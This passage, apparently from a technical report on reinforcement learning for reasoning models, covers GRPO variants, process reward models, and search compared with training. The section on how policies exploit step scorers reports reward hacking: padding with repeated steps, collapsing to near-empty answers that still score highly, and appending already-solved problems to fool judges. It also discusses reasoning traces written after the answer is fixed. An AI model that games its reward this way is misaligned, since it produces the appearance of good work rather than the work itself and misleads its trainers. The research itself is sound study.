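Making R1's traces readable at first lowered its accuracy in mathematics and science considerably, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the first dataset. Reinforcement learning restored most of the lost accuracy in mathematics, but the final R1 still scored below R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond. R1 solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, which took place after its training, so memorised test questions cannot account for most of its ability.

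DeepSeek tried two alternatives to a reward for the final answer and gave both up. One was to reward each step of the reasoning. In general reasoning it is hard to define a step, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, and using a learned judge is risky because the policy can exploit it. Human labels would avoid that risk but would cost too much at scale. DeepSeek still found learned judges useful for ranking finished answers.

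Tree search, in which a program explores many continuations of a partial solution, had worked well for board games, but text offers vastly more possible moves than chess. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could branch, which sometimes left it stuck on poor solutions. The value model that guided the search was also hard to train. DeepSeek says these failures do not rule out tree search. *DeepSearch* (2025) later built it into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), extending traces 256 tokens at a time.

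### Flaws in the formula, and repairs

The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens within each rollout before averaging over rollouts. A wrong rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore gets the same total penalty as one of 1,000 tokens, but only a tenth of the penalty per token. A right answer gets more reward per token if it is short. A variant called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right", removes this length normalisation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO when traces keep getting longer but accuracy does not improve.

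So part of the growth in trace length under GRPO may come from the formula's division by length rather than a need for more reasoning. It is unclear whether this applies to R1-Zero, because the formula in *DeepSeekMath* includes that division but the one in *DeepSeek-R1* does not.

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* objects that the division gives too much influence to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. In a group with seven right answers and one wrong one, the wrong rollout has an advantage of −2.65, whereas rollouts in an evenly split group have +1 or −1. The objection is true of single rollouts but misleading about the update as a whole, where the even group still counts for more. By Bay and Yearick's identity, the seven-to-one group has a multiplier of 0.33 and the even group 0.5. Without the division, the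 multipliers are 0.11 and 0.25, so dividing increases the seven-to-one group's relative influence.

The division changes what training maximises, from p, the probability of a right answer, to 2 arcsin √p when groups are large. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Compared with plain expected correctness, each question is then weighted by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 3.3 for a question the model solves 10% of the time, 2 at 50% and 3.3 again at 90%. The log objective from the previous section gives these questions weights of 10, 2 and 1.1, so GRPO favours hard questions less strongly and also favours nearly solved ones.

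Whether that is a flaw depends on what the trainer wants. In a simplified simulation with 6,000 artificial questions, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved on the hardest questions, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Removing the two normalisations also changes the size of the updates. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates that in groups of eight, removing the standard-deviation normalisation can shrink the advantages nearly threefold, while removing the length normalisation can multiply the loss by between 1,000 and 30,000. A trainer who changes only the formula may therefore see effects caused by the change in update size.

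A group of answers produces no update if all of them are right or all are wrong. Bay and Yearick estimate, from published success rates on about 216,000 mathematical problems, that this happens in 44% of groups of eight. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, all eight answers will be wrong in about two groups out of three.

Even mixed groups overstate the success rate on a hard question. A mixed group of eight contains at least one right answer, so its mean reward is at least 0.125, although the true success rate is 0.05. Measured against that mean, a right answer gets too little credit. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

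Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University addressed the unanimous groups and several other problems in *DAPO* (2025). Their first GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B reached only 30% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported for the same base model. The policy's outputs quickly became almost identical, which they traced partly to clipping. With ε = 0.2, one batch of rollouts can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to only 0.012, but from 0.9 all the way to 1, so an unusual idea that worked gains very little probability.

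DAPO makes these changes to GRPO:

- It raises the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% and leaves the lower one alone.
- It keeps sampling questions until the batch contains only groups with both right and wrong answers.
- It averages over all the tokens in a group, so a token counts equally in long and short rollouts.
- It penalises overlong rollouts gradually, starting at 16,384 tokens and reaching the full penalty at 20,480.
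- It drops the reference-model penalty, on the grounds that a reasoning model has to move a long way from its starting point anyway.

The researchers added most of these changes one by one. The score rose from 30 to 36 when they ignored rollouts that hit the length limit, to 38 with the higher clipping limit, to 41 with the gradual length penalty, to 42 with averaging over all tokens, and to 50 when they skipped unanimous groups. The last change looks the most valuable, but each gain depends on the changes already made, and all of them were measured on one model and one small test.

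DeepSeek had also loosened the clipping, by much more. In the first reinforcement learning stage for R1, it set ε to 10, so a token could become eleven times as likely before the limit applied. DeepSeek found that tighter limits removed the learning signal from many tokens and that looser ones could make training unstable.

Later research recipes use different parts of this list. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO with answer correctness as the only reward, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also starts from DAPO. *AgentMath* (2025) adopts the higher clipping limit and drops the reference penalty, but still averages within each rollout. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) drops only the reference penalty. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most open-source training libraries now average over all tokens. The formulas in *Reasoning Curriculum*, *AgentMath*, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*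 and *PrAg-PO* still divide by the standard deviation, so Dr. GRPO's objection to that step has had less effect on them. The companies that train the strongest open-weight models may do something different.

### Why the reward cannot tell the traces apart

All these repairs change how strongly training pushes and on which questions. They do not give it any information about whether a trace is sound. If the reward depends only on the question and the answer, the general objective from the first section becomes

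J(π) = E_x[ Σ_y Σ_z π(z, y | x) · R(x, y) ] = E_x[ Σ_y π(y | x) · R(x, y) ]

Since R does not depend on the trace z, summing over traces first leaves only π(y | x), the overall probability of each answer. Two policies that give the same answers with the same probabilities therefore have the same J, whatever they write before answering. This also holds for the log objective and GRPO's arcsine objective, because both depend only on the probability of a right answer.

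Four models could each always answer 8 to the pens question but get there differently. One divides the pens into packs (trace A), one reaches 8 through a lucky subtraction (trace B), one writes the same words as trace A after its answer is already fixed (trace C), and one spreads the calculation over forty lines (trace D). All four models score 1. Each model's rollouts all get the same reward, so GRPO does not push any of them towards trace A.

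Trace B's subtraction doesn't work for other numbers of pens, so once the training set is varied enough, the model behind trace B gives different answers from the model behind trace A. The models behind traces C and D can match trace A's model on every question in the set. If they do, adding more questions won't distinguish them.

Training can change the relative probabilities of traces even when the objective rewards them equally. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model has one adjustable score for each trace, and that a trace's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The plain policy gradient then changes each score by the trace's probability times its advantage, multiplied by the learning rate. In the original mix, trace A has a probability of 0.5 and trace B 0.1, and both have an advantage of 0.4. Trace A's score therefore rises by 0.20 times the learning rate, and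 trace B's by 0.04 times the learning rate.

So the ratio of trace A to trace B rises above five to one, whereas an exact version of the filter would have kept it there. Trace A gains only because it was already more common. If the lucky subtraction had been more common at the start, the same arithmetic would have favoured trace B until the subtraction gave a wrong answer on some other question. A real network shares its weights across all traces, so it won't follow this arithmetic exactly, but the reward still gives sound reasoning no advantage over unsound reasoning with the same answer.

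### What still shapes the trace

The token limit is one of the pressures that remain on the trace even when the reward depends only on the answer. A rollout that reaches the limit before answering gets no credit, so traces near the limit have to become shorter or fail. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both accuracy and trace length jumped. A limit of this size doesn't affect trace D, which is only forty lines long.

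The reference-model penalty is the only part of GRPO's basic objective that depends on the wording of the trace. Srivastava and Aggarwal say it is meant to keep the model from drifting into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward. A reference model trained on human text usually favours readable text, so the penalty indirectly helps keep traces readable.

In practice this protection may be slight. DeepSeek set β to 0.04 for DeepSeekMath but to only 0.001 for R1-Zero. With β at 0.001, the penalty for doubling a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5 is about 0.0002, while advantages are around 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so over the whole run the penalty limited how fast the policy drifted more than how far. R1-Zero's mixing of languages shows how far the traces could move. Many later recipes have no such penalty, and even a strong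 one could not distinguish trace A from trace C, which uses the same words.

PPO subtracts the same penalty from the reward at every token, so the total penalty grows with the length of the trace. DeepSeek suggests that this may also unintentionally discourage long reasoning.

The strongest pressure towards an informative trace probably comes from the task. When a problem needs more consecutive steps than the network can carry out in a single pass, a model that writes nothing useful will get it wrong, so the outcome reward favours writing out intermediate results. R1's behaviour fits this account. In the Nature supplement, DeepSeek reports that R1 used fewer than 100 tokens on a question like 1 + 1, fewer than 7,000 on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest ones. Some of the extra tokens may have gone on dead ends, so the figures do not show how much of each trace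 was needed to reach the answer.

The model also needs to write down only what it cannot do in a single pass. In their medical experiments, Bürger and colleagues showed how other influences on an answer can go unmentioned even when the trace is necessary. A large model may not need the trace at all on a problem as easy as the pens question, in which case neither the task nor the reward favours trace A over trace C.

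## What changes when each step is rewarded?

An outcome reward gives every token in a rollout the same credit, whereas a process reward scores each step separately. In principle, a process reward can score trace A, which divides the pens into packs, higher than trace B, which reaches 8 through a lucky subtraction. Whether it does depends on what the scores measure, which varies by method.

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GRPO that normalises step scores across all rollouts in the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the trace. If three steps have normalised scores of +1, −2 and +1, tokens in the third step get +1, those in the second get −1, and those in the first get 0. Tokens in the first step get no credit, even though that step was good, because of the mistake in the second.

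### Scores from human labels

A *process reward model* is usually a language model that reads a question and a partial trace, then predicts a label for the latest step. It learns from labelled steps, so what its score means depends on how those steps were labelled.

For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind had annotators compare model-written solutions to GSM8K problems against reference solutions. The annotators marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake were labelled correct, and the mistake and all later steps incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

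Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI did this at a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. Annotators could mark a step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. The researchers mainly showed them solutions with wrong answers that the current scorer rated highly, because the scorer must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, where a large scorer supplied the labels instead of annotators, selecting solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

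Ranking whole solutions requires combining the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct. If every step scores 0.98, a two-line solution like trace A gets 0.96 and a forty-line one like trace D gets 0.45. Adding the scores would favour trace D instead.

### Scores from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps automatically. After each step of a model's solution, a second model, the "completer", continues the solution several times, and a program checks the final answers. The *soft* label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The *hard* label is 1 if any continuation reaches it and 0 otherwise.

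Suppose a trace for the pens question begins "3 pens cost 2 pounds", and 6 of 8 continuations then reach the right answer. After the next step, "so one pen costs 0.67 pounds", only 2 of 8 do, because most continuations multiply 0.67 by 12 and get 8.04. The soft labels are 0.75 and 0.25, while both hard labels are 1. If steps are scored by the change in success rate, which researchers call *progress*, the second step gets 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.22, because there are so few continuations.

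Wang and colleagues compared their hard labels with human judgements of 160 steps from GSM8K. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations per step, the labels agreed with the human judgements 86% of the time. More continuations reduced agreement, which they attribute to false positives. The arithmetic supports this, because if a bad step leaves a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. They nevertheless used hard labels with eight continuations from a 7-billion-parameter completer for the full dataset. They found no substantial difference between scorers trained on hard and soft labels.

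### Correct steps and useful steps

In the example, the step about 0.67 pounds is correct to the nearest penny, and it also makes the right answer less likely. An annotator would probably accept it, while a progress score marks it down. The opposite happens in trace B. The table uses the 60% success rate from earlier in the report as the starting point, with further invented figures for the continuations:

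| Step | Sound? | Success rate before | Success rate after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A: "12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs" | yes | 0.60 | 1.00 | +0.40 |
| Trace A: "4 × 2 = 8" | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Trace B: "12 − 3 = 9" | no | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| Trace B: "9 − 1 = 8" | no | 0.25 | 1.00 | +0.75 |

An unjustified subtraction gets the highest score because, once the trace contains the number 8, every continuation gives 8 as the answer. The step scores of each trace add up to +0.40 because each intermediate success rate is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only the last rate minus the first. Any two traces that start from the same question and end in the right answer therefore have the same total progress, however good or bad their reasoning is.

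A learned scorer may be more accurate than the labels it was trained on, because it learns from many questions, and a subtraction like trace B's usually leads to a wrong answer on the others. Uesato and colleagues found some evidence of this in a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right. Across all steps, its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels 77%. They suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer, but warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

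### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that if the aim is more right answers, it is better to reward steps for usefulness than for correctness. A model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach a solution, and a reward for correctness alone would discourage them. They prefer to measure progress, the change in the chance of success that a step produces, rather than the raw success rate after the step, because the raw rate also gives the step credit for a good starting position. Under the raw rate, a step that lowers the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.70 would outrank one that raises it from 0.30 to 0.50.

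They also show that rewarding the policy's own progress adds nothing to training. The policy gradient already credits each step with the change it makes to the policy's expected reward, so adding that change again leaves the average direction of the update the same. They instead measure progress with a different model, called the *prover*. A prover that always solves the problem is no use, because it succeeds after any step and so gives every step a score of zero. A prover that almost never succeeds is no use either, because its scores are all close to zero.

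One way to make a suitable prover is to give the policy K attempts and keep any right answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a step raises p from 2% to 10% on a hard question, which is progress of 0.08 for the policy itself. With K = 8, the prover's success rate rises from 15% to 57%, which is progress of 0.42. With K = 100, it rises from 87% to almost 100%, and the progress is only 0.13. Setlur and colleagues likewise found that K should be above 1 but not too large. Provers weaker than the policy could also help, as long as their scores distinguished between the policy's steps.

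They trained scorers to predict the prover's progress and added these scores to the outcome reward. On Gemma 2 models, reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy with a fifth to a sixth of the samples that a learned outcome reward needed, and final accuracy was more than 6% higher. Earlier automatic step rewards had gained only 1 to 2%. These results measure only the accuracy of answers. The method is not designed to reward sound reasoning, and its rationale allows for incorrect steps that help.

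### Implicit step rewards

Sampling continuations after every step is slow. *Implicit* process rewards avoid it by training a scoring model on final answers alone, in a form that splits into a score for each token. The total score of a trace is the logarithm of a ratio between the probability that the scoring model gives the trace and the probability that a reference model gives it. Training makes this total high for traces with right answers and low for the rest. Because the log-probability of a text is the sum over its tokens, each token has its own share, which *AgentRM* (2025) writes for step t as:

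r_t = β · log [ π_φ(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ]

Here s_t is the text so far, a_t is what comes next, φ marks the scoring model, and β sets the scale. If the scoring model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the token's score is β × 0.69. The score again measures progress, since it equals the difference between two successive estimates of the final reward.

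In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), scorers of this kind ranked MATH solutions better than the baselines did, with a better trade-off between accuracy and resources used. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve them further, perhaps because those labels also come from final answers and contain little that the scorers hadn't already learned.

PRIME uses implicit scores in reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, it samples rollouts, checks the answers, and keeps questions with both right and wrong rollouts. It updates the scoring model on those outcomes, then updates the policy with a mixture of token scores and outcome rewards. Retraining the scoring model on the policy's latest outputs should make it harder to exploit. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) says implicit scores need to be more faithful as step-level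 supervision, and *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that token-level scores fit their training data but often generalise poorly.

### Judges that write out their reasons

A process reward model can also be generative, writing an assessment instead of only outputting a number. But judging a step may require the ability to solve the problem. To reduce this requirement, He and colleagues designed TP-GRPO, a method that uses signs in the trace itself.

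When the answer is right, the judge checks the trace for acknowledged errors, finds the step that caused each one, and assesses the steps in between. When the answer is wrong, the judge marks the steps that the final written solution relies on and labels the others uncertain. TP-GRPO then merges neighbouring steps with the same verdict into one "thought", so repeating a good step brings no extra reward.

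In a rollout with the right answer, sound thoughts keep the advantage they would have had under ordinary GRPO. Flawed thoughts get that advantage minus α times the group's success rate, where α is a constant. If α = 1, a flawed thought in a group with two right answers out of eight has an advantage of 1.73 − 0.25 = 1.48, so training still makes it more likely. With six right out of eight, the advantage is 0.58 − 0.75 = −0.17, so training makes it less likely. If all eight are right, every advantage under ordinary GRPO is zero, but TP-GRPO still gives the flawed thought −1, so it can discourage bad reasoning on questions that the model always answers correctly.

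He and colleagues tested the method on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Outcome-only GRPO | TP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 48.1 | 49.6 after 850 steps | 50.1 after 140 steps |
| 7 billion parameters | 63.8 | 65.3 after 400 steps | 67.2 after 214 steps |

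The step counts overstate the saving because they leave out the compute used to run the judge and the rollouts that He and colleagues discarded for lacking a step reward. He and colleagues also chose the 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint partly by its score on AIME 2025, one of the five benchmarks. A 4-billion-parameter judge worked almost as well as the 32-billion-parameter one, which supports their claim that the judge need not be a strong solver. But they compared accuracy, so their results don't show whether TP-GRPO's traces contained fewer mistakes.

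Reinforcement learning can also train the judge. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a judge only for correctly predicting whether a solution's answer is right, on the grounds that checking the steps well will improve its predictions. This assumes that the validity of the steps determines whether the answer is right. It doesn't in Trace B, where a judge could lose reward for correctly calling the subtraction unsound.

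### What the comparisons found

The early experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the benchmarks are far too easy for current models. Uesato and colleagues' study is still unusual, though, because people checked the reasoning. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a right answer came with at least one major mistake in the trace. For each model, annotators checked 200 solutions with right answers. The outcome-only method was STaR's sample-and-filter loop.

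| Training | Selection among 96 samples | Wrong answers (%) | Flawed traces among right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human-written solutions | majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Outcome only | outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human-written solutions, then outcome only | outcome reward model | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| Human-written solutions, then outcome reward model | outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
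| Human-written solutions, then process reward model | process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The first two rows show nearly equal accuracy but very different reasoning. In one flawed trace, the model reached the right number of face masks after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The trace figures are imprecise, though. They range from 7.9% to 31.7% in the first row and from 4.8% to 18.0% in the second, depending on whether one annotator or both had to find a mistake.

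The better model in the second row had imitated human solutions and received no step rewards, so this contrast doesn't isolate the effect of step rewards, although it is often taken as evidence for them. The last three rows are closer to a test. Once the model had learned from human solutions and a reward model was choosing among its samples, reinforcement learning with human step labels produced no fewer flawed traces than the alternatives. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the outcome reward model having already learned to check steps.

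Lightman and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether a process reward model, which scores each step, is better than an outcome reward model at choosing among finished solutions. Their generator, based on GPT-4, wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The solutions ranked highest by the process reward model were correct 78.2% of the time, well ahead of both the outcome reward model and majority voting. On recent school-level science and mathematics exams, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. Because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions, Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which both were trained on the same solutions, and the process reward model again did better.

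They deliberately did not train the generator on the scores. Doing so would have tested the scorer harder, because a policy in training can move towards outputs that the scorer wrongly rates highly. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should judge scorers by their effect on the policies they train.

Wang and colleagues trained policies on step scores using PPO. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% for PPO with an outcome reward model. On MATH, it rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3%. The outcome reward came from a learned model, not an exact check of the answer, so the result doesn't show that step scores beat RLVR. After training, the scorer became less useful for choosing solutions. On MATH, it picked the right answer 41.1% of the time, compared with 42.3% for majority voting. Wang and colleagues attribute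 this to the policy having improved beyond the scorer's ability to judge it.

A more recent comparison does use an exact check. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO under five different rewards. Their step reward needs no learned scorer, because it is the share of the model's steps that match calculations in the human reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test questions and the quality of the traces on 45:

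| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Valid traces | Difference from reference length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7 | 0.22 | 6.5 |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| 50% steps, 50% outcome | 57.4 | not reported | not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.8 | 0.40 | 3.6 |

Step rewards have a clear advantage in accuracy over outcome rewards, but they also use human solutions, which the outcome reward doesn't. According to the paper's abstract, training on steps alone produced more valid traces than training on outcomes alone, but the paper's table shows the opposite. About 10 of 45 traces were valid with the step reward, 18 with the outcome reward and 27 with the 90:10 mixture. The difference between 10 and 18 could be due to chance, but the difference between 10 and 27 is less likely to be.

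In the same data, the share of steps that matched the reference was, surprisingly, lower after training that rewarded this share (0.64) than after outcome-only training (0.77) or before any training (0.79). Either the 45 questions are unrepresentative or the policy learned something other than what the reward was meant to teach. Palandye and colleagues noticed that these traces sometimes repeated steps or digressed before returning to the calculation.

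### How policies exploit step scorers

Repeated steps are what we would expect from a policy that exploits a weakness in this reward. A trace with one matching step and one wrong step scores 0.5, but adding eight more copies of the matching step raises the score to 0.9. The length penalty limits this padding but doesn't remove the incentive for it. Summing the scores rewards padding even more directly, and it also compounds errors in a learned scorer. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a method called PURE departs from the usual sum because summing lets a policy benefit from a few steps with mistakenly high scores.

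*Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes a direct way to detect exploitation by training a policy on step scores alone and tracking both the scores and the true accuracy. If the scorer is sound, the two should rise together, but sometimes they diverge quickly. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B using only rewards from a scorer trained on human labels. Around iteration 30, the model's responses shrank to almost nothing, in some cases just two line breaks, but still scored highly. This may be because a scorer trained to find mistakes finds none in an empty trace.

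A scorer trained without ground-truth labels was also exploited in these experiments, but much later. When the researchers kept the PRM800K solutions but replaced the human labels with that scorer's, the empty responses disappeared. This suggests that the human labels contributed to the problem and are not automatically the safer choice.

*ScalePRM* (2025) reports a similar collapse when generative judges' verdicts on whole solutions served as the reward, with no check on response format. Policies trained against the step-by-step judges reached the maximum reward within 50 to 100 training steps, while their accuracy on MATH and AIME fell almost to zero. They had learned to append unrelated problems that they had already solved. The same thing happened with a judge trained only on outcomes, but not until about step 400. After the researchers required exactly one answer, with nothing after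 it, training against their best step-by-step judge produced a better policy than training with exact answer checking.

DeepSeek rejected step rewards partly because of this risk. *VeriGate* also treats learned step scores as unsafe for the main reward, since a policy can exploit their systematic errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with a program that checks each operation against its declared input and output types. An empty or padded trace can't pass as a well-formed operation under this check, but the check covers only the properties that somebody has specified. For example, trace B would pass a type check because its subtractions take numbers and return numbers.

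Better training examples may also help. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic verification to construct traces with a known first error, because sampled continuations give little control over the type or position of the error. It notes that scorers still struggle to find the first error in a trace.

### When step rewards preserve the best answers

A scorer that makes no errors can still steer a policy away from right answers if it rewards the wrong combination of steps. Suppose a trace can have up to 40 lines, each true line earns 1 point, and a right answer earns 10. On a hard question, a policy that fills all 40 lines with true but irrelevant statements earns 40 points. Another policy writes 15 lines of dead ends that earn nothing, writes 25 true lines and answers correctly, for a total of 35, so the policy that never solves the problem scores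 higher. If a right answer earned 20 points, the second policy would win by 45 to 40.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give the general condition. Their paper is about agents that choose which tools to use, but the same reasoning applies if each action is the next step of a trace. At any point, some next steps are best for the total process reward and some are best for the final outcome, assuming that the policy continues as well as possible. Every policy that is optimal for the process reward is also optimal for the outcome if and only if, at every point:

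best steps for the process reward ⊆ best steps for the outcome

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The condition concerns the total remaining reward, so a step may score badly if it leads to better ones later. A tie can violate the condition, because a policy may then choose the step that is worse for the outcome. Wu and colleagues tested the idea in an artificial task where they could compute the best policy exactly. As they made the step rewards agree more closely with the outcome, the decisions that models learned also moved towards agreement with it.

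*Potential-based shaping* is a standard way to satisfy the condition. The designer gives every partial trace a value Φ, and each step earns the difference it makes:

step reward = Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

Over a whole trace, these rewards add up to the final Φ minus the initial Φ. The initial value depends only on the question. If all finished traces have the same final value, the step rewards add the same amount to every trace for the same question, so they can't change which trace is best. They can still speed up learning by giving feedback earlier.

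Progress works almost the same way, with the success rate as Φ. The final value is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so total progress ranks traces exactly as the outcome does. But Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress under the prover, not with the progress of later steps. The prover can influence training only because the differences then don't cancel, but for the same reason the shaping guarantee doesn't apply. They instead rely on a prover chosen so that its scores correlate with the policy's own progress.

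The guarantee is a drawback for anyone who wants sound traces, because potential-based shaping leaves all right answers equally good, including trace B's. Wu and colleagues' condition is looser, because it allows the process reward to be highest for only some of the steps that are best for the outcome. A reward could therefore rank trace A above trace B without reducing accuracy, but only if its scores measured soundness and not just the chance of success. The condition also describes the best possible policy, which training may not find.

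### Sound steps that the answer does not depend on

A scorer that judged soundness perfectly would distinguish trace A from trace B, but not from trace C, which has the same words as A but was written after the model had settled on 8. Uesato and colleagues similarly warned in 2022 that a written trace need not represent the model's internal reasoning, even when training supervises every step.

Progress measured with the policy's own continuations is a partial exception, because it depends on how the policy behaves. If the model would answer 8 whatever it wrote, its success rate is 1 before the first step, so every step of trace C scores zero. In trace A, by contrast, "12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs" scored +0.40. But a zero doesn't prove that the model ignored a step. In trace A, "4 × 2 = 8" also scored zero, because by then every continuation would have done that multiplication.

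Using these scores as a reward would not make the model depend on its trace either. A model that always answers 8 can make no further progress, and rewarding the policy's own progress gives the same update, on average, as rewarding the outcome. When the scores come from a separate prover or a learned scorer, even the partial exception no longer applies, because neither has information about how the policy would have answered without the step.

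## Does training find reasoning that search over the original model would miss?

Outcome rewards and step rewards make some of the traces a model already writes more likely and others less likely. Training may therefore add no new reasoning. Sampling the original model enough times and picking out the good attempts might give the same answers. Researchers test this by comparing trained models with searches over the original models.

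### Searching without training

The simplest search method is *self-consistency*, or majority voting, which samples many answers to the same question and picks the most common one. It ignores how each trace reached its answer. In the pens example, 60 of the 100 invented rollouts end in 8, so majority voting picks 8. Ten of those 60 come from trace B, which reached 8 through a lucky subtraction.

Extra samples make the result of the vote more certain, which helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model is right 30% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always be right when the wrong answers are all different, but almost always wrong when 40% of the attempts give the same wrong answer.

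Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base, which had had no reinforcement learning, with a copy they trained using GRPO. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the original model's single attempts were right 10.0% of the time and the trained model's 19.3%. When the original model voted among 16 attempts, its yearly scores averaged 16.7%. Voting recovered about 70% of the gain from training, but used 16 times as many samples. Voting also helped the trained model, raising its score to 25.8%. These figures are noisy because each year has only 30 problems, and voting didn't help the original model at all on the 2023 problems.

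On 30% of the problems, at least one of the original model's 16 attempts was right, so the vote missed nearly half of the problems it could have solved. *Best-of-N* sampling is meant to find such rare right answers by scoring every attempt and keeping the one with the highest score. The scorer can be a process reward model, as in Lightman and colleagues' experiments, or a reward model trained on final answers.

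Best-of-N selects the trace with the highest score, even when the scorer is wrong. Suppose 1 trace in 100 contains a flaw that makes the scorer rate it above every sound trace. Best-of-N then selects a flawed trace 15% of the time with 16 samples, 63% of the time with 100, and almost always with 1,000. More search therefore helps at first by finding better traces, then does harm by finding traces that the scorer overrates. Policies trained on step scores exploited scorer errors in a similar way, but best-of-N can do so without any change to the model's weights.

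A model's own probability for a text is a convenient scorer, but it favours short answers, as does the product of step scores in the previous section. For example, a 100-token answer with a typical token probability of 0.90 scores higher than a 200-token answer with one of 0.93. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, tested this scorer with Qwen2.5-7B on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Choosing the sample with the highest total probability gave 62.6% accuracy, slightly worse than a single cautious sample (63.1%). Choosing by the average per token, which removes the bias towards short answers, gave 67.2%.

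*Tree search*, which DeepSeek tried and abandoned, scores unfinished traces and extends only the most promising. Talwar and colleagues tried a simple form in which they ran 16 samples side by side, and every 64 tokens kept the 4 most probable beginnings and copied them to make 16 again. This raised the score on MATH-500 to 70.0%, but lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, to 29.7%, from 31.4% for a single cautious sample. A scorer that misjudges a trace does more damage in tree search than in best-of-N, because tree search discards traces before they are finished.

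*Prompt optimisation* searches over instructions instead of traces, looking for wording that raises average accuracy on a set of practice questions. In OPRO, a language model sees earlier prompts with their scores and proposes new ones. GEPA also has a model read the traces of failed attempts and suggest changes to the prompt, and it keeps several prompts that each do best on some of the practice questions. Neither method changes the answering model's weights, so any improvement comes from ability the model already had.

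Zhang and colleagues showed how much a trace's first few words can affect accuracy. Their trained model began its traces with "Alright, I have this problem". When they forced the original model to begin with "Alright" and let it generate the rest, its accuracy on AIME rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain from training. Forcing "Alright, I" raised it to only 11.6%, so the effect is sensitive to small changes in wording.

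### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

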